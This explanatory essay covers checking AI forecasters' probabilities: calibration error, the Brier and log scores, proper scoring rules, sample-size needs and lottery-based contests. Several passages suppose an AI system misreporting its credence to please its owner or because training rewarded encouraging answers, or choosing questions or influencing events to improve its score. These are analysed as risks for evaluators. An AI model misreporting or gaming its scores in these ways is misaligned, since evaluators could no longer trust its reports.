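# Eliciting Calibrated Credences from AI Systems That Know More Than Their Evaluators

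## The problem of checking a system that knows more than its evaluator

People now ask AI systems for the probability of future events, from interest-rate decisions to the results of medical research, and must decide how far to trust the answers. Someone who knows less about the subject than the system may be unable to judge its reasoning, but can still record the probability and compare it with the outcome. Over many forecasts, these comparisons can help show whether the system's probabilities can be trusted and, under some conditions, whether it states what it believes.

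Suppose a fund that finances drug development asks an AI system how likely a new drug is to beat placebo in a late-stage trial. The system answers 70%. Its explanation covers receptor pharmacology, the history of a dozen related compounds and the statistics of the trial's design, and nobody at the fund can follow all of it. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) points out that trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a successful drug can earn billions a year, so even a small change in the estimated probability of success can decide whether development continues.

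The fund is the evaluator, the person or institution that asks for forecasts, scores them and may act on them. The system's credence is the probability it actually assigns to the drug's success, and its report is the probability it states. The evaluator sees only the report. The question is resolved once the trial has ended and someone has recorded the result. The fund can then compare the 70% with the outcome.

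### Why the evaluator cannot grade the reasons

Checking an AI system's explanation, the natural first step for an evaluator, can take far longer than producing it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a commercial forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would be halved by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, the system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which a reader could spend weeks checking. Alexander instead asked a second AI system, which gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster, who gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake with it.

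Experts struggle with this kind of grading too, even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days in October 2026 to grade five AI systems on ten research problems. According to Harvard FAS, one of the main findings from the project's previous round was "how hard it is to check these solutions", and the referees had noticed plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail at the difficult ones. A forecast is even harder to grade from its text. Every sentence in the fund's explanation could be true and 70% could still be a bad estimate, because the estimate also depends on how the system weighed the facts and what it left out.

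A persuasive explanation is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts, many of them eminent, and found that they did barely better than chance. Harford (2026) recounts this history in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* and remarks that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification".

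A predicted outcome is far easier to check than the explanation behind it. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that collects predictions about drug trials, a problem the paper calls hard "even for domain experts". Most of the platform's questions ask whether patients on the treatment did better than the comparison group by a statistically significant margin on one named measure. Entrants submit their answers before a three-month window opens and are scored only on trials whose results first become public during it. An evaluator needs very little pharmacology to read the published result, even though predicting it may take years of study in the field.

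Making sure that nobody could have looked the answer up does take work. Wang and colleagues built an automated search for early mentions of results, then checked 50 trials by hand, reading more than 200 webpages for each. They found no early mention of the results for 49 of the trials. For the remaining trial, someone had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. This checking is tedious, but an evaluator can do it, or pay someone else to do it, without understanding the drug.

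### How little one outcome tells

Seeing whether the drug works will teach the fund very little about the 70%, and not enough to justify moving much money. There are two hypotheses to compare: that events to which the system gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and that they happen half the time, so the system does no better than a coin flip. A success is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so an evaluator who began with even odds should now give that hypothesis 58%. If the drug fails, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the figure drops to 37.5%.

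A hundred such forecasts provide much stronger evidence. If 70 of the 100 drugs succeed, the ratio is 1.4 to the power 70 times 0.6 to the power 30, or about 3,700 to 1 against the coin. Finer distinctions need more data, since the same 70 successes favour a true rate of 70% over one of 60% by only about 9 to 1. These ratios also hold only if the trials are independent. Ten trials of closely related compounds may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than ten independent trials.

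A single outcome can count heavily against a report near 0 or 100%. One failure refutes a forecast of certain success, and if an event happens that one forecaster put at 5% and another at 50%, it counts ten to one in favour of the second. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. But events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and critics can easily pick out a striking miss afterwards. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters underestimated AI progress year after year.

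The evaluator therefore has to judge the system's track record, and most of the theory of calibration and scoring rules is about how to turn such a record into a number.

### Three faults behind a bad forecast

Say the record is poor, and far fewer than 70% of the drugs given 70% succeed. That could come about in quite different ways.

The system may have learned from too few examples of drugs that didn't work, because companies and journals publish successes more readily than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) hypothesizes that language models overestimate the chance of success for this reason, and proposes to test this on 200 to 500 completed trials. The hypothesis is plausible but untested. The closest measurement found that models were too pessimistic, but it concerned whether trials would run to completion, which can happen even when the drug doesn't work. Fezzi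 (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models about 675 cancer trials. About 75% ran to completion, while the models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%.

The system may instead have had good information and made a poor estimate from it. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the four models in Fezzi's results, answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.223, where lower is better. Answering 75% every time would have scored 0.185. Yet the model's answers did carry information, since given one completed and one stopped trial, it ranked the completed one higher about 77% of the time. Fezzi improved the score to 0.148 without adding any evidence to the model's answers, by rescaling them with a formula fitted on other trials in the set. Comparisons between the four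 models are harder to interpret. All of them read identical prompts, but they could also name the exact registry number of 43 to 69% of the trials from the design alone, so they brought different memories to the task.

The report may also differ from the credence. The system's credence might be 40%, and it might report 70% because its training rewarded encouraging answers or because its owner wants the trial to go ahead. The difference can be harmless. Most of the winning programs in one series of forecasting tournaments average several forecasts, apply a correction and limit the result to a set range before they submit it, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. The submitted number then differs from the one the underlying model first produced, and it usually scores better.

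These faults need different remedies. Missing information calls for more data, and a poor estimate calls for better training or a correction like Fezzi's. If the system's report differs from its credence, the remedy is to change what the system gains by its answers. But a record of only reports and outcomes can look the same in all three cases. For example, Fezzi's table would show the same figures if DeepSeek's model had held moderate credences and stated extreme ones.

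### AI forecasters and the best humans in 2026

In 2026 it stopped being safe to assume that AI forecasts are plainly worse than human ones. If they were still plainly worse, all this would matter less, because the fund could ask a good human forecaster and ignore the AI.

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom Tetlock's later research identified as unusually accurate. Some of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Early in the year superforecasters still led by 0.017 on the Brier score, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026. But in July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* already listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable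 from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that chance alone would often produce a gap that large between equally accurate forecasters. Harford reports that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and answering 50% to every question would score 50.

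Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this reading. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the dispute, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment also notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a high rank on market questions may partly reflect copying. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

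FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids a stale baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the forecasting bots. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100.

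| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | no |

A lead of 20 points is large. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, it means the bots gave about 57%, whereas a lead of 0.26 means they gave 69.8%. On these figures, the title of Wilson's (2026) spring report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, is fair, although its sample of 99 shared questions was compatible with anything from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. For the summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which is no evidence that the professionals were really ahead but doesn't prove that the two sides were equal. Ranked individually, four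 of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In the November essay, Alexander makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The claim is based on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, accepts that AI has come close but calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The summer FutureEval figures, which appeared twelve days after Alexander's essay, are good enough evidence that AI forecasters equal top human performance, but not that they beat it.

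Even a firm finding of parity would only describe average performance. Two forecasters can have the same score over a hundred questions while each knows far more than the other on some of them. De Neufville describes a bot that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents, and estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. The bot probably knew more than most of its human rivals on the Ethiopian question. Superforecasters did better on the Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision. By Good Judgment's account, they stayed at 100% for a rate cut while an AI system fell below 90%, and the Fed cut rates. So the fund can't conclude from a good overall record that the system knows more than a specialist about this drug. Wang and colleagues found that simple statistical models sometimes outperformed language models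 on drug trials. But the fund's difficulty arises whenever the system knows more about this trial than the fund does, even if it isn't the best forecaster in the world.

### What the check needs

The comparison works only if the question resolves. Alexander's question about colds will not resolve until 2040, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring season.

Someone also has to record the outcome fairly. Only 15.7% of the "stopped" trials in Fezzi's data listed lack of efficacy or futility as the reason, and many stopped because they had not recruited enough patients. The share of trials that completed is 75%, 88% or 94%, depending on which stopped trials the evaluator counts, so the same forecasts can look too cautious or too confident. The test is also unfair if the system has already seen the outcome. The best model ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 90% of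 the time, with patient numbers withheld from the prompt because the registry updates them after a trial stops. Another model did so 72% of the time on trials that reached their final status after its training cutoff in December 2025.

The forecaster must also not influence the outcome. The fund asked for a probability so it could decide whether to pay for the trial. If the system reports 30% and the fund withdraws its money, the trial may stop, the registry will list it as stopped, and a careless evaluator will credit the system with a good forecast.

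## How calibration and accuracy are scored

### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) expresses this condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the reported probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is therefore the frequency of the event among questions that received the same reported probability.

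Meteorologists were already making this comparison in the middle of the last century. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set 85 forecasts of rain against the weather that followed:

| Forecast probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecasts were higher, but in every band from 20% upwards the forecasts were too high. A reliability diagram graphs such a table, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Brier's points for the upper four bands lie below it, and the one for the highest band is about 40 percentage points too low.

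The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The evaluator sorts the N forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − rₖ|

Bin k holds nₖ forecasts with an average report of rₖ, and fₖ is the share of their events that happened. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins, which is still a common choice. Suppose the fund from the earlier example has 200 resolved forecasts. The system gave 100 drugs a 70% chance of success, and 60 succeeded. It gave the other 100 a 20% chance, and 25 succeeded. Each bin holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is the simple average of the 10-point and 5-point gaps, or 0.075.

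Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose one bin runs from 60% to 80%. The system gives 50 drugs a 62% chance of success, of which 36 succeed, and 50 others a 78% chance, of which 34 succeed. The average forecast and the overall success rate are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the drugs with the lower forecast succeeded more often.

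Narrow bins hold few forecasts each, so chance alone produces gaps between the average forecast and the observed frequency. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts, ten in each of ten bins, the frequency in a bin will typically differ from the average forecast by about 10 percentage points. The ECE will then be near 0.10, even though the true error is zero. With 10,000 forecasts, it would be near 0.01. An ECE therefore means little without the number of forecasts, which is a good reason to call it "estimated calibration error", the name *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers and which keeps the abbreviation. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts one compromise, adding bins for as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from each bin to the next.

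No choice of bins removes the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE reliably unless the evaluator assumes something about the forecaster. To see why, suppose that every report is a different number close to 50%. In one world, each event has a 50% chance. In another, the event always happens at some reported values, such as 50.1%, and never happens at others, such as 50.2%, with no pattern to which values are which. Since no number comes up twice, the record looks like a series of coin flips in both worlds. But the squared ECE is about 0 in the first world and about 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least about 0.125 in one of them, however long the record.

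Real forecasters are unlikely to be that erratic. If their errors change gradually from one probability to the next, the evaluator can learn about a report of 71% from reports of 70% and 72%. Chatterjee and Barber use this to measure calibration without bins. They sort the forecasts by stated probability, multiply each forecast's error (outcome minus report) by the next one's, and average the products. The expected average is zero if the forecaster is calibrated. If its reports are too high or too low over some range, neighbouring errors there tend to share a sign, which makes the average positive.

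### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about the individual cases. Suppose half of all drugs in late-stage trials succeed. One forecaster gives every drug a 50% chance. Another gives half of the drugs a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed. Both forecasters have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps a fund choose between drugs.

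*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. An evaluator who knows only the base rate can produce them.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, does distinguish between the two forecasters. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens. The other scores 0.1² = 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.9² = 0.81 one time in ten, which averages 0.09. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles all these scores.

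In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. Take all the forecasts with the same report r, and let f be the frequency with which their events happened. Their average squared error is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term on the right is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is what would remain if the report were exactly right. Averaged over all groups, f(1 − f) equals b(1 − b), where b is the overall base rate, minus the variance of the frequencies across groups. The whole score is then

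Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum, which Murphy called reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, which he called resolution, measures discrimination, or how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events. The table applies the formula to the two forecasters above and to a third, who sorts the drugs as well as the second but says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%.

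| Reports | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst ECE of the three, 0.10, but is still far more informative than the one who always says 50%. The evaluator can easily correct its overconfidence by reading every 100% as 90% and every 0% as 10%, but no such adjustment can make a constant 50% informative.

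Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines miscalibration as the score of the original forecasts minus their score after recalibration. It defines discrimination as the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score after recalibration. DeepSeek's model ranked Fezzi's cancer trials fairly well but did worse than a constant 75% forecast because its miscalibration was larger than its discrimination. Recalibrating its forecasts by rescaling them improved its score from 0.223 to 0.148, so its miscalibration was 0.075, about twice its discrimination of 0.037.

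An evaluator has to test recalibration on different questions from those used to fit it, as Fezzi did. If every report is a different number, replacing each one with the "frequency" for that number just replaces it with its own outcome, and the recalibrated score is a perfect zero. Any short record has a milder version of this problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that computing the decomposition from a sample makes the score that recalibration could achieve look better than it is.

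The Brier score and ECE also rank real language models differently. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored 23 models on events from the prediction market Kalshi. The market prices had a Brier score of 0.187 and an ECE of 0.069. Llama 4 Scout had a better ECE, 0.060, but a much worse Brier score, 0.219. These models are now old, but newer results are similar. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one model trained with different scoring rules as rewards. On 965 new questions, the version with the best Brier score, 0.1648, had an ECE of 0.057, while another had a Brier score of 0.1653 and an ECE of 0.043. Differences this small deserve caution, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 965 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins.

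### Scores that reward an honest report

Brier's main concern in 1950 was that forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts to suit the scoring formula instead of the weather. He wrote that a scoring scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

Some natural scoring schemes fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that a report of 70% scores 0.7 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the forecaster's credence is 70%, its expected score from reporting r is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%. ECE also fails, because a forecaster can sometimes lower it by misreporting.

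A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's credence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof uses the same algebra as Murphy's decomposition. Let the credence be p and the report r. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only r, and (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gets the best (lowest) expected score. With a credence of 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.21, reporting 80% has 0.22, and reporting 100% has 0.30.

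The proof concerns the forecaster's beliefs, which may be wrong. A proper rule removes one motive for misreporting those beliefs but does not correct them. If the drug's real chance is 40%, a system that honestly reports a credence of 70% will on average score 0.09 worse than one that reports 40%.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better. A forecaster with credence p who reports r expects a score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The derivative with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so this rule is also strictly proper. Metaculus' points for bots and professionals are scaled differences between log scores.

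The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for rare events. Suppose a drug has a 1% chance of causing liver failure and the system reports 0.1%. Compared with an honest report of 1%, this worsens the expected Brier score by (0.009)², or about 0.00008, which is too small to notice. It worsens the expected log score by 0.014, which is also small but about 170 times larger. If the liver failure happens, the Brier scores for reports of 1% and 0.1% are 0.980 and 0.998, while the log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A report of zero would then get a log score of minus infinity, which no later success could make up for. An evaluator who cares about small risks has good reason to use the log score, perhaps with a limit on how extreme a report may be.

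Proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance is 70% and the forecasters report 90% and 51%. The Brier score favours 51%, which is slightly closer to 70%. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours 90%. Both rules reward honesty but weigh errors differently, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter.

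### One theorem for all proper rules

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe every proper scoring rule by means of a convex function, one whose graph never dips below its tangent lines. Their theorem sharpens earlier results by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. For a yes-or-no event, and with scores for which higher is better, it covers all rules except those that assign infinite scores in odd places. Such a rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function G, with slope G′, such that

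score if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
score if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r).

It is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, which means that its graph has no straight stretches. (Where the graph has a corner, any line that touches it there from below can supply the slope.)

A forecaster with credence p who reports r expects a score of p times the first line plus (1 − p) times the second, which simplifies to G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). This is the height at p of the tangent to the graph of G at r, so choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent. The graph lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the highest tangent at p is the one that touches the graph there, and the forecaster must report p to get it.

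Conversely, any proper rule gives a convex G. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the credence p. An honest forecaster gets the highest of these lines at each p, so G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, and any such edge is convex.

For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Putting this into the two formulas gives the Brier scores −(1 − r)² and −r². The log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that the literature uses both sign conventions, so readers comparing papers need to check the sign.

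### Why predictable events score better

G(p) is the score that an honest forecaster with credence p expects. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50%, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. An honest forecaster therefore expects a better score on more predictable events, even if it knows the exact chance of every event.

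Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards certainty as well as honesty. Suppose a forecaster is at 50% and is about to read a document that will move its credence to 90% or to 10%, with equal probability. Let G(p) be the score an honest forecaster expects when its credence is p. Because G is convex, the average of G(0.9) and G(0.1) is at least G(0.5), and under a strictly proper rule it is higher. A forecaster that could choose its own questions, or make the events themselves more predictable, would therefore have a reason to pick questions it can answer with more certainty or to influence the events.

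Forecasters who answer different questions are hard to compare by score, because some questions are harder to predict than others. A system that predicts whether trials will be registered on time may score 0.05, and one that predicts whether Alzheimer's drugs will work may score 0.22, yet the second may be a much better forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Scores also depend on how far away the outcome is. Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores generally improved as an event approached, because more of the answer was already public. They excluded forecasts from the last three hours and compared each model's score with that of the market price at the same moment.

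Evaluators often express the comparison as a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. DeepSeek's model, which scored 0.223 against a reference of 0.185, has a skill of about −0.2, or +0.2 after Fezzi's correction. Skill scores are easier to read than raw scores, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally not proper. The divisor depends on the outcomes, so some outcomes count for more than others and the forecaster can gain by leaning towards them. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting a reference score without dividing avoids this problem for any number of forecasts, provided the forecaster cannot influence the reference, because it changes every possible report's score by the same amount.

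### How many forecasts a check needs

If a calibrated system assigns 70% to each of 100 independent events, the number that happen will vary by luck. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), about 4.6 percentage points, so anything from about 61% to 79% is consistent with calibration. The fund could not tell from such a record whether drugs given 70% succeed 70% of the time or 65%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts.

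An evaluator can work out in advance how long a record it needs. Suppose it wants to know whether events with a stated probability of p₀ really happen at some other rate p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if p₀ is right (a one-sided test), and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate is p₁. The usual approximation for the number of independent forecasts is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

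| Stated probability | Actual rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | about 140 |
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

The last four rows are about detecting whether a risk is twice as large as stated. Whether the evaluator can tell depends mostly on how many bad outcomes it sees. In 800 forecasts, it expects 8 bad outcomes if the risk is 1% and 16 if it is 2%, and it needs about that many to tell the difference. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.2%, it expects the same numbers in 8,000 forecasts. A shorter record with no bad outcomes is weak evidence that the risk is as low as stated, because even if the true risk is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 forecasts will include none.

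This kind of check works well for ordinary uncertainty but badly for small risks, where evaluators often most want reassurance. Few evaluators will have 8,000 comparable questions about a drug's rarest side effects, let alone about disasters.

All these figures assume independent events. If every pair of events has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times its value under independence. With 100 forecasts of 70% and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 4.6 points to about 15. Even a million forecasts would leave it above 14, because the events share some cause and the record contains only one draw of that cause. Correlation within small groups increases the error less. If the 800 forecasts of a 1% risk come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, the evaluator needs about 3,000 forecasts instead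 of 800.

A record on a forecasting site can look longer than it is because many questions belong to the same event. The 72,136 yes-or-no markets in Yang and colleagues' data come from only 1,367 events, an average of about 53 per event. "Who will win the NBA championship?" is one event with a separate market for each team. A forecaster that gives each of the 30 teams a 1-in-30 chance is certain to look calibrated, since exactly one team wins every year, so the evaluator learns nothing from the 30 resolved questions. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event before averaging across events, which keeps a single large event from dominating the result.

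Witkowski and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which either all the events happen or none do. They prove that no contest can then be sure of finding the best forecaster, however many events it includes. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) treats the cases in between. In its model, each event may be strongly correlated with up to b others. The number of events that suffices for the paper's method grows as b², so it is a hundred times larger for b = 10 than for b = 1. A better method might need fewer. Even for independent events, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that any contest that reliably picks a forecaster within ε of the best of n needs a number of events at least proportional to log(n)/ε². Adding forecasters raises this minimum only slightly, but halving ε quadruples it,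 so reliably ranking AI systems that are nearly tied would take many events.

### What the proof of honesty assumes

The proof for the Brier score shows that a forecaster does best by reporting its credence. It assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, has nothing else to gain from its report, and cannot affect the event through its report. Using a proper scoring rule does not ensure that any of these assumptions hold.

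Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster may misreport its credence if it has something else to gain. Suppose the drug's owner built the system, and a higher forecast makes the fund more likely to pay for the trial. If this benefit is worth k times the report r, in the same units as the Brier score, a system with credence p maximises −(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + kr by reporting p + k/2. With k = 0.6, a system whose credence is 40% reports 70%, which is 30 points too high. The evaluator can reduce the distortion by giving the score more weight. Making the score count for ten times as much cuts the shift to 3 points but doesn't eliminate it, and the evaluator may not know how large k is.

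*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states that the standard results assume a prediction cannot influence what it predicts. This assumption is easy to overlook in the proof above because the notation treats p as fixed while the forecaster varies r. If announcing a low probability makes the fund withdraw and the trial fail, p depends on r. The forecaster can then influence the term p(1 − p), so the proof no longer holds.

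Even without outside stakes or influence, a forecaster may not maximise its expected score. A risk-averse person who is paid according to the Brier score will shade reports towards 50%, because this narrows the gap between the payments for the two outcomes. A scoring rule gives a system no reason to be honest if the system is indifferent to its score. In many real settings, forecasters care only about scoring higher than someone else.

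### When only the winner gets a prize

A fund that tests five AI systems and buys only the one with the best score is running a winner-takes-all contest. The Good Judgment Project also ran one when it gave the top 2% of forecasters in its tournament the title of superforecaster. Forecasters in such a contest want to come first, so a good expected score is useful to them only as far as it helps them do that.

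Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict one event and the one with the better Brier score wins. The first forecaster's credence is 80% and the second's is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it estimates its chance of winning at 20%. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%. This misreport worsens its expected Brier score only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

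People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the American college basketball tournament. Landgraf later explained the method, which was to model the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then search for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was a sensible way to compete, but the organisers got a forecast tuned to the competition, and part of the effort went into studying rivals.

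Even if every forecaster reports honestly, the contest can fail to pick the best one. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) note that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and three forecasters report 40%, 50% and 60%. The 60% forecast scores best if the event happens, and the 40% forecast scores best if it doesn't, so the forecaster who was exactly right never wins. Over many independent questions this kind of luck evens out, but over a few it can decide the result.

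Changing the formula cannot solve the problem as long as the reports and outcomes determine the winner. For each pattern of outcomes, a given forecaster either wins or loses, so there are only finitely many possible sets of results for that forecaster. But the forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must lead to exactly the same results, and the forecaster cannot strictly prefer the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues therefore conclude that no deterministic contest is strictly truthful.

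Their repair is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. Let R be 1 minus the Brier score, so that it lies between 0 and 1. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so it can raise its chance of winning only by raising its own expected R, which is highest when it reports honestly because R is strictly proper. The forecaster at 80% who faces a rival's report of 90% now does best by being honest. By its own estimate, reporting 80% gives it a 50.5% chance of the prize, while reporting 95% gives it 49.4%. The lottery also deals with dislike of risk, since a forecaster that prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk.

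But the prize is awarded almost at random, because with n contestants no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Averaging these chances over many events doesn't raise the limit. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose another version that holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1.

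A contest decided by lotteries needs more events to identify the better forecaster reliably. In the drug example, one calibrated forecaster says 90% or 10% and the other always says 50%. The first is better and wins each lottery with a probability of 58%, so over 100 independent events it takes the prize about 95% of the time. If both reported honestly, adding up their Brier scores would pick it almost every time.

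The version with many lotteries is truthful only if the forecasters believe that the events are unrelated, so that learning about one would not change their view of another or of how rivals will do on it. A fund whose questions all concern similar compounds cannot assume this. It can instead use the averaged lottery, which stays truthful under any correlation, but then the best system will usually not win. Neither lottery works with the log score, because the score's penalties are unlimited and a probability of winning cannot fall below zero.

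## How calibration tests can be gamed

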